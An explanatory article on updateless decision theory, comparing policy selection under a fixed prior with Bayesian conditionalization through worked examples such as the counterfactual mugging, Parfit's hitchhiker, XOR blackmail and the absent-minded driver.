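# Updateless decision-making and learning from evidence

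## What does it mean to decide without updating?

Updateless decision-making is an approach in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and aims. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. On the usual view, a rational agent that learns something new first revises its beliefs, then does whatever looks best by the revised beliefs. An updateless agent skips the revision. It uses the beliefs it started with to choose the plan that looks best overall, where a plan specifies what to do after each observation the agent might make. When an observation arrives, the agent does what the plan prescribes for it. The two kinds of agent usually act the same way, but in some cases they act differently, and the philosophers and AI researchers who study those cases disagree about which agent is right.

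### Beliefs and evidence

Both ways of deciding start from the Bayesian view that beliefs come in degrees, which behave like probabilities. Suppose someone is about to leave the house and has not yet looked out of the window. The sky may be dark or clear, and later it may rain or stay dry. This person assigns a probability of 0.3 to a dark sky and rain, 0.1 to a dark sky and no rain, 0.1 to a clear sky and rain, and 0.5 to a clear sky and no rain.

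These numbers are the person's *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns before receiving the observations in question. Each of the four possibilities is a *branch*, one way things could go under the prior. It is still called a branch after an observation rules it out, and the term doesn't imply parallel worlds. The *observation* is what the person sees at the window.

The person looks out and sees a dark sky. The standard rule for what to believe next is *conditionalization*, which sets the new probability of each claim to its old probability given the evidence. Following the procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the person first sets the probability of every branch that conflicts with the evidence to zero, which removes the two clear-sky branches. The two dark-sky branches have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to only 0.4, so the person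 then multiplies both by 2.5 to make them sum to 1. Rain now has probability 0.75 and dry weather 0.25. Before the person looked out, rain had probability 0.4, the sum of the dark-sky rain branch (0.3) and the clear-sky rain branch (0.1).

Because the factor is the same for every dark-sky branch, rain is still three times as likely as dry weather among those branches after the observation. Both kinds of branch include a dark sky, so seeing one gives no reason to change their relative probabilities.

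### Two procedures

To get from beliefs to choices, decision theorists add *utilities*, numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that carrying an umbrella reduces the agent's utility by 2 in any weather, and that rain without an umbrella reduces it by 5.

An *updateful* agent conditionalizes and then picks the act with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities. Write P for the prior, u for the utility function, o for the observation and w for a branch, followed out to its final outcome. The agent's choice is the act a that maximizes

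Σ P(w | o, a) · u(w),

where the sum runs over all the branches. Under a dark sky, carrying the umbrella is worth −2 and leaving it is worth 0.75 × (−5) = −3.75, so the agent carries it. Under a clear sky the probability of rain is 0.1/0.6, or one in six, and leaving it wins by about −0.83 to −2.

An *updateless* agent chooses among policies. A *policy* is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions, and the agent selects the policy π that maximizes

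Σ P(w | π) · u(w),

and then, on observing o, does π(o), the action that the policy assigns to o. The observation appears nowhere in the sum. It comes in once the ranking is over, when the agent has to find its place in the policy.

With two observations and two acts, there are four policies. Always carrying the umbrella is worth −2 under the prior. Never carrying it is also worth −2, since rain has a prior probability of 0.4. Carrying it only under a clear sky is worth −2.7. Carrying it only under a dark sky loses 2 units on the 40% of days that start dark and 5 on the 10% that start clear and turn wet, so it is worth −1.3. This is the best of the four policies, and the updateful agent behaves the same way.

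The vertical bar in these formulas raises an older dispute. Evidential decision theorists treat an act as evidence about which branch is actual, while causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. As Meacham (2010) points out in *Binding and Its Consequences*, one can rank whole strategies in either way, so the dispute is largely separate from whether to update. But it does matter that the probability of a branch may depend on the agent's entire policy, including the parts the agent never gets to carry out. In *UDT1.01*, the pseudonymous Diffractor (2024) builds this in by defining the environment as a function that takes the agent's whole policy and the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. Other people sometimes respond to an agent's policy, as do machines that predict what people will do, but the weather does not.

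### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example of a disagreement between the two procedures comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands Heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands Tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on Heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, when Omega explains the rules and reports that the coin landed Heads. The agent must then decide whether to pay.

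(In Nesov's telling the sides of the coin are the other way round and the prize is $10,000. The smaller prize leaves the structure as it was.)

If utility goes up in step with dollars, the two policies compare like this:

| Policy | Heads branch | Tails branch | Value under the prior | Value after seeing Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on Heads | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 | −$100 |
| Refuse on Heads | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

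The prior gives each branch a probability of one half, so the policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450. An updateless agent therefore pays. An updateful agent has conditionalized on Heads, so it assigns the Tails branch a probability of zero and refuses, because paying would lose $100 and refusing would lose nothing.

Nesov set up the problem to rule out easy reasons to pay. An agent that knew of the game beforehand could sign a contract with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega. Paying would then be the cheaper option even for an updateful agent. But the agent had no warning, so whether Omega gets the money depends only on what Nesov calls "your ritual of cognition". The game happens once, so the agent has no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulates that, if the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics is right, the coin lands the same way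 in nearly all the worlds, so the agent cannot justify paying by assuming that a real twin somewhere is collecting the prize.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether to pay. One defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. In that case, Omega says it would have handed over the prize, but it simulated asking for $100 and saw a refusal. Anyone in that position would wish they were someone who pays, and being such a person means paying when asked. Another commenter replied that the coin has already landed, so paying now cannot make the prize any more likely. Both have their arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether a calculation that gives half its weight to an outcome known not to have happened should guide the decision now.

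Another objection in the same discussion shows how an updateless choice depends on the prior. There might also be a "No-mega", left out of the plain version of the problem, which pays only those who *would have refused* Omega. If p is the prior probability of meeting No-mega, 1 − p is the probability of meeting Omega, and the prize is $1,000 in each case, then the paying policy is worth $450 × (1 − p) and the refusing policy $1,000 × p. Paying is therefore better only when p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. An updateless agent with a higher p refuses Omega, even when it can see that it has met Omega and not No-mega. Updateless choice thus favours paying only if the prior makes beings like Omega common enough relative to beings that reward the opposite behaviour.

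### Where the idea came from

Similar cases appeared a little earlier. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described an idea of Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives a gold coin only to a traveller who would have given the beggar a penny. Von Korff proposed that one should plan all one's future decisions to maximize current expected utility and then stick to the plan, which in this case means giving the beggar the penny.

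Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, from August 2009, pulled together ideas then circulating on LessWrong into the version that later work builds on, which soon became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai framed it as a design problem and asked the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output, Y. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, so choosing Y amounts to settling what happens wherever S, or anything logically equivalent to it, is run on X. The algorithm assigns probabilities to the ways the world might unfold given each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. The probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but Dai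 left open how it would work.

On this approach, the counterfactual mugging can be written in a few lines of code. On Heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if the output is to pay. On Tails, it runs Omega's predictor to predict S's output on that same input, "heads", and adds the prize if the prediction is that S pays. One output of S therefore affects both runs, and the AI's goal gives each run a weight of one half. Even if Omega is fallible, paying is better with a $1,000 prize as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than ten percentage points.

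Dai wanted to solve more than this one puzzle. In *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), Dai mentions uncertainty about one's own place in the world, rather than about what the world is like, and *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that one has not yet computed but that follow from what one already knows.

Dai's first version picked the best output for the input at hand. A revision a few months later, the version in the formula above, picked the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) writes out both versions formally. In the revised version, the algorithm first calculates the best mapping without using any input. When an input arrives, it returns the output that the mapping assigns to it. If the algorithm stores the mapping, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

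Meacham reached much the same rule in academic philosophy, through a debate about agents who cannot bind themselves to a course of action. Under Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", an agent should follow the strategy with the highest expected utility by its *initial* probabilities, which in practice means doing what it would have bound itself to do. Meacham finds it arbitrary to take whatever the agent happened to believe first as the initial probabilities, and prefers something like the probabilities it ought to have with no evidence.

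An updateless agent can still use evidence. Diffractor's short version is that "observations are for locating yourself". Dai's post partly explains how: the algorithm can disregard any program that never runs it on the input it has received, as long as its output doesn't affect that program in some other way. It can do so without setting the program's probability to zero and rescaling the rest. Meacham makes a related point in a footnote. The agent's current beliefs don't affect how it ranks strategies, but a strategy prescribes different acts for different states of belief, so what the agent has learned still affects what it does.

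It is still odd that the updateless agent takes its umbrella on the same mornings as a neighbour who looks up at a dark sky and becomes 75% sure of rain. The agent ranks its policies by a prior in which the probability of rain is 40%, and it keeps using that figure even when the sky is black. It decided what to do about dark skies before it looked.

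## How can an agent with a fixed prior behave as if it had learned?

The updateless agent and its neighbour agree about the umbrella because, in cases like that one, a policy's value is a sum with a separate term for each observation the agent might make. The agent can improve one term without changing the others, and the act that maximizes a term is also the one that conditionalization recommends.

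### A medical test

Suppose a doctor must decide whom to treat for an illness that 10% of patients have. A test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of well patients. Treating an ill patient is worth +10, treating a well patient is worth −3, and not treating is worth 0 in either case. The doctor's prior therefore assigns a probability of 0.09 to a patient being ill and testing positive, 0.01 to being ill and testing negative, 0.18 to being well and testing positive, and 0.72 to being well and testing negative.

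Two possible results and two possible acts make four policies:

| Policy | Piece from positive results | Piece from negative results | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | +0.36 | −2.06 | −1.70 |
| Treat if positive | +0.36 | 0 | +0.36 |
| Treat if negative | 0 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value 0.36 is 0.09 × 10 − 0.18 × 3, and −2.06 is 0.01 × 10 − 0.72 × 3. Treating the patients who test positive adds 0.36 to a policy's value, whatever the policy does about the others. An updateless doctor compares the four totals and adopts "treat if positive".

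An updateful doctor decides after seeing the test result. A positive result has a prior probability of 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so a doctor who sees one thinks the patient is ill with probability 0.09/0.27, or one third. Treatment is then worth 10/3 − 2, or about 1.33, so the doctor treats. After a negative result, the probability of illness is about 1.4% and treatment is worth about −2.82, so the doctor doesn't treat.

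Both doctors treat the same patients, though one calculates a benefit of 0.36 and the other 1.33. The smaller number is the average over everyone who takes the test, including the 73% who test negative and get nothing from the policy. The larger number is the average over only those who test positive, which is 0.36 divided by 0.27. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the benefit, so the doctors agree on whether to treat.

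### The general argument

Let s be the state of the world (here, ill or well), o the observation and a an act. P(s, o) is the prior probability that s and o occur together, and u(s, a) is the utility of doing a in state s. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σₒ Σₛ P(s, o) · u(s, π(o)).

The outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over states. For a given o, the inner sum involves the policy only through π(o), the act it assigns to that observation. Write W(o, a) for the value of this inner sum when the act is a:

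W(o, a) = Σₛ P(s, o) · u(s, a).

The value of the policy is now the sum of W(o, π(o)) over all observations. If the agent is free to pick any act for each observation, it gets the largest total by choosing the act with the largest W for each observation separately.

An updateful agent that has seen o uses the conditional probabilities P(s | o), which are P(s, o) divided by P(o). It therefore values each act at

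Σₛ P(s | o) · u(s, a) = W(o, a) / P(o).

P(o) is the same positive number for every act, so dividing by it leaves the ranking of acts unchanged, including any ties. The best policy therefore assigns to o an act with the highest updated expected utility.

The result also has a compact form. Let x be what nature shows the agent, drawn with probabilities μ, let y be the agent's act, and let f(x, y) be the payoff. Then

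E[max over y of f(x, y)] = max over g of E[f(x, g(x))],

where E is the average over x, and g ranges over all the functions from observations to acts. On the left, the agent waits to see x and then picks the best act. On the right, it picks an entire function beforehand. The two sides are equal provided that μ does not depend on which g the agent picks.

An agent that has to choose a single act for every x can do no better than this, and usually does worse. The doctor's best single act is to treat no one, which is worth 0, while matching the act to the test result is worth 0.36. Waiting for information helps because it allows this matching, and a policy already specifies an act for each result. Before the test takes place, both doctors would pay up to 0.36 for it.

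Other fields use this result without reference to updateless agents. Mathematicians call it an interchange rule because it exchanges the order of maximizing and averaging (or minimizing and averaging, if they work with losses). In statistics, the lecture slides *Statistical Decision Theory* define the "Bayes decision function" as the rule with the lowest average risk, where each possible truth is weighted by its prior probability. The statistician thus uses the prior to choose a policy for every possible data set before any data come in.

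### What the argument assumes

The derivation held the probabilities P(s, o) fixed while the policy varied. This is reasonable for the doctor, because the doctor's plan for positive results doesn't affect who is ill. The derivation also assumed that the payoff in each branch depends only on the act the agent takes there, which rules out *cross-branch dependence*, where what the agent does or would do in one branch affects the payoff in another. The counterfactual mugging breaks this assumption, because the prize on Tails depends on what the agent would do on Heads.

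Neither condition has to hold perfectly. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from an identity that holds whether or not the branches interact:

E(u | φ) = Σₒ P(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o).

Here φ can be the supposition that the agent responds to a certain observation in a certain way. They conclude that an updateless agent will "behave updatefully" in a branch if φ has a negligible effect on the probabilities of the branches and on the expected utility of the other branches. They credit Dai with a similar point from November 2009. The medical example gives an idea of what counts as negligible. Under the prior, treating positive patients is better than not treating them by 0.36, so the updateless doctor will keep treating them unless doing so lowers the expected utility from the other branches by more than 0.36 in total.

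The agent must also be free to combine acts as it likes. *Convex integral functionals of regular processes* (2015) states the interchange rule for sets of functions that are "decomposable". Roughly, if two functions belong to such a set, so does any function that follows one of them in some cases and the other in the rest. *Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021), on planning under uncertainty over several stages, gives a similar condition for equality. A clinic that had to treat all its patients alike would not meet this condition. It could only treat everyone or treat no one, and it would choose to treat no one, even though patients who test positive gain 1.33 on average from treatment.

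The argument does not cover observations with a prior probability of zero. For such an observation o, W(o, a) is zero for every action a, so all actions rank equally under the prior, and the conditional probability that an updateful agent would need is undefined.

A less obvious requirement is that the agent has a single prior and ranks options by expected utility. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2007) consider agents that are too unsure to settle on one probability distribution, so they keep a set of candidates and judge each option by its worst expected loss under any of them. In their example, the agent must predict whether Y is 0 or 1 and loses 1 if it is wrong. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it sees another quantity, X, but it has no idea how X relates to Y. Before seeing X, its best rule is to predict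 1 whatever X is, for an expected loss of 1/3. After seeing X, it can no longer exclude any probability for Y. The worst case for predicting 1 is now a certain loss, so the agent does best to toss a fair coin, with an expected loss of 1/2. This happens whichever value X takes, so the agent knows in advance that it will abandon its rule.

The inconsistency arises because the worst case overall is not a combination of the worst cases for each value of X. Before the agent sees X, a single distribution has to cover both values, and no distribution that makes Y equal to 1 with probability two thirds can also make Y certain to be 0 after each value of X. Once the agent has seen X, it guards against whichever distribution is worst for that value alone. Grünwald and Halpern note that this kind of inconsistency cannot arise when the agent has only one distribution.

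### Many observations in a row

So far the agent has made one observation and acted once. Usually it acts, sees what happens and acts again, and its earlier acts affect what it sees later. Marcus Hutter covers this case in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), which models an agent that exchanges outputs and inputs with its environment for a fixed number of cycles. Each input includes a reward, and the agent wants the largest total. Hutter defines the best agent in two ways. On one definition, it picks at the outset the policy with the highest expected total reward under the prior. On the other, it decides cycle by cycle. After a history h, it gives each act a the value

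Σₓ P(x | h, a) · [r(x) + V(h, a, x)],

where x is the next input, r(x) is the reward in it, and V is the expected reward from carrying on in the best way after that. The probabilities in this formula are conditional on everything that has happened so far, so this agent updates constantly. Hutter states that the two definitions give the same behaviour if the final cycle stays fixed.

The model therefore allows the environment to respond to what the agent has done. For example, a doctor's first prescription can change the result of the second test. But the model does not allow the environment to respond to what the agent *would* have done after a history that never took place.

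The condition about the final cycle matters too. If the agent always looks a set number of cycles ahead, its final cycle keeps moving later, and it starts to count rewards that it used to ignore. Hutter notes that the policy it selects in one cycle can then differ from the one it selected in the previous cycle. The agent has kept its prior but changed what it is maximizing, so for its later choices to agree with its plan, the utility function must also stay fixed.

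Memory raises another difficulty. Suppose a driver passes two identical junctions and cannot remember at either one whether it is the first or the second. One entry in the policy governs both acts, so what the driver should do at one junction depends on what the same entry makes the driver do at the other. The driver also needs beliefs about which junction this is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses a 1997 result on such problems by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Given a suitable rule for these beliefs, an agent following the best policy never sees a gain in departing from it at a single point, so long as it takes its behaviour at other points as given. This is weaker than the agreement between the two doctors. The agent sees no such gain exactly when no slight shift towards another act would raise the policy's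 expected utility, and this may also be true of policies other than the best one.

### Dai's urn

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives an example of ordinary learning called "Return of Bayes". An urn holds 5 red and 5 white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, an AI receives the list of colours so far and gives a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The score is 0 if the AI was certain and right, and well below 0 if it was confident and wrong. The AI tries to maximise its average score over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn.

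In Dai's sample run, the first four balls are red, red, white and white, and the AI's predictions for them are 0.5 (5/10), 0.444 (4/9), 0.375 (3/8) and 0.429 (3/7). Each prediction is the fraction of the balls left before that draw that are red. A Bayesian would reach the same probabilities by conditionalizing on the draws, but the AI never conditionalizes. Dai expects it to deduce that this rule gives the best average score. If it can't, it could generate random functions from histories to predictions, calculate each one's average score, and keep the best.

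The 4/9 is a good place to see how this works. It is the policy's entry for the history "one red ball so far". Over all the possible orders, two reds come first with probability 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, and a red followed by a white with probability 5/10 × 5/9 = 5/18. If the policy's entry for this history is q, that entry contributes

(2/9) · log q + (5/18) · log(1 − q)

to the average score, and nothing else in the policy affects this amount. An expression of the form A log q + B log(1 − q) is largest when q = A/(A + B), which in this case is 4/9. The agent was only trying to maximize a score, but in doing so it has carried out the division in Bayes's rule.

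The two weights in that expression add up to 1/2 because the other half of the orders begin with a white ball. In those runs, the AI never receives the input "one red ball so far", so their scores don't depend on q. They add a constant to the total, which doesn't change which q gives the highest total. Doubling the two weights so that they add up to 1 wouldn't change it either. This is why Dai's algorithm can ignore programs that never call it with the given input, without rescaling the rest, provided that its output doesn't affect them in another way, such as through Omega's predictor.

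The AI scores about −7.98 over Dai's full run, which is better than the −10 scored by a forecaster that gives a probability of 0.5 every time. The AI would get the same score whatever the order of the balls, because the 252 possible sequences of colours are equally likely and the probabilities it gives to the successive colours always multiply to 1/252.

### What learning means for such an agent

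An agent with a fixed prior can still respond to evidence. The prior in the urn example assigns probabilities to whole sequences of colours, so it already settles how the agent should react to each ball. Other priors also give red a probability of 0.5 on the first draw but lead to different reactions. If a fair coin decides the colour of each ball separately, the probability that the second ball is red after a red first ball is still 0.5. If the balls are red at some unknown rate, and every rate is equally likely, it rises to 2/3. For Dai's urn it falls to 4/9. An updateless agent can hold any of these priors, and its reaction to a red ball depends on which one it holds.

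Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, make the same point about predictors in general. They start with a set of hypotheses about where some data come from, give each a prior probability, and look for the single predictor with the lowest expected logarithmic loss (the logarithmic score with its sign reversed). That predictor is the average of the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Ortega and colleagues point out that, although the prior is fixed, the predictor's forecast after any run of data is an average that uses the updated weights.

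If a predictor with a fixed prior gives the true hypothesis probability p, its total log loss exceeds that of a predictor who knew the truth from the start by at most log₂(1/p), however long the data go on. For p = 1/1,000, the excess is at most about 10, the same as the loss from assigning probability 0.5 to each of ten outcomes that occurred. Over a long enough sequence, the average excess per prediction is close to zero. The guarantee fails if p is zero, but conditionalizing wouldn't help in that case either, since it never raises a probability from zero.

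Ortega and colleagues use this result to explain a method of training neural networks. The network has a memory, and its designers train it on many tasks drawn from some distribution, adjusting its weights to reduce the average loss. The trained network can then adapt to a new task by changing the contents of its memory while its weights stay fixed. It behaves as if it were performing Bayesian updates, though it never explicitly computes one. The training resembles an updateless choice because it selects a way of responding for its average performance over a prior. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) lists the conditions for this ideal match with Bayesian updating: the network must be able to represent the best solution, training must find that solution, and the network must need its memory.

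For an updateless agent, learning means responding to information in the way it judges best by its prior. This doesn't make the agent less flexible, because "conditionalize, then take the best act" is a mapping from observations to acts, and so is one of the policies it can choose. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, observe that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on what it sees, but the reverse is not always true. They add that conditioning is usually the best policy, and that the policy selector does better where the two methods differ. This comparison uses the prior as its standard, which an updateful agent facing Omega would not accept.

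The agent also doesn't have to write out its policy in advance. An updateless doctor can wait for the test result and, if it is positive, consider only the two joint probabilities that involve a positive result, 0.09 and 0.18. She then does the same arithmetic as the updateful doctor, except that she doesn't divide by 0.27 at the end. This shortcut works only because treating patients who test positive doesn't affect those who test negative.

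## When does the best policy differ from the best choice after updating?

The two doctors agree because three conditions hold. Their plan for one result doesn't affect the payoff from the other, it doesn't affect the probability of either result, and each result calls for a single decision. If any of these conditions fails, the best policy may require an act that the agent would reject after updating.

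Without the conditions, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σₒ Σₛ P(s, o | π) · u(s, o, π),

where the probability of a branch and the payoff in it may both depend on the whole of π. In the counterfactual mugging the payoff does, and in Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail the probability does. The absent-minded driver breaks the sum in another way, because one journey can contain the same observation twice.

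### Payoffs that depend on another branch

An updateful agent refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging, whether it reasons causally or evidentially, because once it has seen Heads, paying would neither cause it to win a prize nor be evidence that it will.

To see how accurate Omega has to be for paying to be the best policy, suppose it predicts correctly with probability p, both for agents that would pay and for agents that would refuse. A payer now sometimes misses the prize, and a refuser sometimes gets it by mistake. The two policies are worth

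Pay: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × p × $1,000

Refuse: ½ × (1 − p) × $1,000.

If Omega predicts correctly with probability p, paying is worth $1,000p − $550 more than refusing on average, so it is the better policy when p exceeds 0.55. At p = 0.9, paying is worth $400 and refusing is worth $50. For a cost c and a prize b, the threshold is ½ + c/(2b). With the cost still at $100, that is 0.505 for Nesov's original prize of $10,000 and 0.75 for a prize of $200. If the prize is $100 or less, paying is never better, even with a perfect predictor.

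It matters that Omega predicts payers and refusers equally accurately. Suppose 95% of people would pay, and a predictor guesses "pay" every time. It predicts 95% of people correctly, but a refuser has the same chance of the prize as a payer, so the best policy is to refuse.

### Evidence about the predictor

An updateless agent can use a predictor's track record. Suppose the agent's prior gives equal probability to two kinds of predictor, one that is right 90% of the time and one that guesses and is right half the time. Before the toss, the agent sees how the predictor did on ten earlier predictions about other people, some of whom paid and some of whom refused. A policy can then include an instruction such as "on Heads, pay if the record is good and refuse if it is bad".

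Let p(r) be the probability that the next prediction is correct, given record r. The policy's value has a separate part for each record, and each part involves the same comparison as above, with p(r) in place of p. The best policy therefore pays exactly when p(r) exceeds 0.55. p(r) is about 0.63 after seven correct predictions out of ten and about 0.52 after six, so the agent pays if the predictor got at least seven right.

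The agent thus responds to the record as an updateful agent would, but it doesn't respond to the coin that way. Its response to a good record doesn't affect what it gets after a bad one, so it can choose the two responses separately. It can't do this for Heads and Tails, because its response to one affects what it gets after the other. It also couldn't do this for Omega and No-mega, because No-mega pays only those who would have refused Omega. If the earlier predictions had been about the agent itself, it couldn't choose its responses to good and bad records separately either, because its policy would have helped to produce the record.

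### Policies that change what the agent is likely to see

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a promise that nobody can enforce. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with numbers. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the traveller will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot force the traveller to pay but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The traveller considers death as bad as losing $1,000,000.

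The observation in question is "I have reached the city", and how likely the traveller is to make it depends on what the traveller would do next:

| Policy in the city | Chance of getting there | Piece from the city | Piece from the desert | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | −$990 | −$10,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | 1% | $0 | −$990,000 | −$990,000 |

Paying is by far the better policy, and would be even if the driver's predictions were barely more accurate than a coin toss. But both standard theories tell an updateful traveller to refuse. Once in the city, the causal traveller is already safe and gains nothing by paying. The evidential traveller already knows the rescue has happened, so paying would be evidence only of a $1,000 loss. A traveller who can foresee this reasoning can't honestly promise to pay, and will probably die.

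Newcomb's problem looks similar, but updating makes no difference to the choice. An agent can take just an opaque box, or take both it and a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. In a variant in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, the predictor is right 75% of the time, so agents who take one box average $750,000 and those who take both average $251,000. The agent sees nothing that depends on the prediction, so it has nothing relevant to update on. The evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both, because they disagree about whether to count an act as evidence.

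Updating does make a difference when the large box is transparent and the predictor fills it only for agents that would leave the $1,000 behind if they saw it full. An evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, as a causal agent does, so both kinds usually find the large box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the $1,000 is equivalent to paying the driver. They note that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and suggest that the visible money or the moral pull of repaying a rescuer may explain the difference. If people pay because they feel they owe a debt, the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay supports updateless choice less than it first appears to.

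In XOR blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, the causal agent gets the right answer and the evidential agent doesn't. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the agent's house has termites. It then sends a letter asking for money, but only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and the agent won't pay. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) Yudkowsky, in the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, objects to the name because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, since the sender didn't put the termites there.

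Suppose the prior probability of termites is 1%, termites would do $10,000 of damage, the sender of the letter asks for $100, and the predictor is never wrong. An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever the house has no termites, so it pays 0.99 × $100 = $99 on average. It gets no letter when the house has termites, but it still loses 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 on average to the damage, for a total expected cost of $199. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when the house has termites, and its expected cost is just the $100 from termite damage.

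When the letter arrives, the evidential agent reasons that if it pays, the house must be sound and it loses $100, while if it refuses, the house must have termites and it loses $10,000. So it pays. The causal agent reasons that paying won't change whether the house has termites, so it refuses, which is also the best policy.

The branch with the letter contributes −$99 to the paying policy's expected value and −$100 to the refusing policy's, so the two are almost equal there. The evidential agent goes wrong when it updates, because it divides each contribution by the probability of getting the letter under that policy. Dividing −$99 by 0.99 gives −$100, while dividing −$100 by 0.01 gives −$10,000, so refusing looks a hundred times worse. The agent also ignores the branch with no letter, which contributes another −$100 to the paying policy and nothing to the refusing policy. Dividing by the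 probability of the evidence did the doctors no harm, because that probability was the same whatever they did.

Defenders of evidential theory have answered some older problems of this kind by saying that an agent aware of its own inclinations learns nothing more from its act. Another reply is that an agent should choose only what still looks best supposing it has already decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither reply helps here, because the link between paying and a sound house comes from the rule for sending the letter and not from a hidden inclination. An agent with perfect self-knowledge would still pay, and so would one that was already sure it would pay.

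Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, treat the case as a decisive objection to evidential theory, though they concede that some readers will be tempted to pay. Their conclusion seems too broad, because the case counts against evidential reasoning only when the agent updates before choosing. An evidential agent that ranked whole policies by its prior would compare −$199 for paying with −$100 for refusing, and would refuse.

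*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* raises a complication for causal reasoning about policies in a footnote. A causal agent sees a reason to adopt a policy only if doing so can still affect the prediction, so the best policy for the agent can depend on when it ranks policies. In the desert, a causal traveller would gladly commit to paying, since this would change what the driver detects. But if a predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, no plan the agent made later could affect the prediction.

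### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads to his house (payoff 4), and beyond the second there is only a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so his policy must be the same at both.

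If he can't randomize, the best he can do is always continue and sleep at the motel. If he can, he might continue with probability p at each exit. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose he follows this plan and comes to an exit. Two rules give different probabilities that it is the first one. Piccione and Rubinstein prefer a rule based on the number of visits to each exit. If he made the trip many times, he would be at the second exit twice for every three times he was at the first, so the probability that this is the first is 3/5. A rival rule divides the probability of each journey equally among the exits on it. One journey in three ends at the first exit and the other two pass both, so the first exit gets 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3.

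The same split arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Someone wakes once if a fair coin lands one way and twice if it lands the other, and can't tell the wakings apart. As *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) sets out, one rule gives a probability of 1/3, on waking, that the coin landed on the side with a single waking, and the other gives 1/2. People who hold these views are called "thirders" and "halfers".

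Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on which rule is right, but they show that someone who counts journeys can lose money. Suppose that at every waking someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed on the side with one waking and loses $1 if it landed on the side with two. A halfer thinks the sides are equally likely and accepts each time. The halfer wins $1.10 half the time and otherwise loses $1 twice, for an average loss of 45 cents.

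Even if the driver counts visits, he still has to decide how much he is choosing when he chooses at an exit. Suppose he thinks he is setting p afresh for this exit and for any later one. With a probability of 3/5 for the first exit, he values p at

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is largest at p = 1/3. He now wants to continue half as often as he planned, though he always knew that he would reach an exit. But if he had been driving with p = 1/3 all along, he would be at the second exit less often, and his beliefs should be different. The only value that he would have no wish to revise in this way is p = 4/9.

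In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) let the driver's beliefs change along with the p he is considering. Their driver maximizes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which gives a p of about 0.53.

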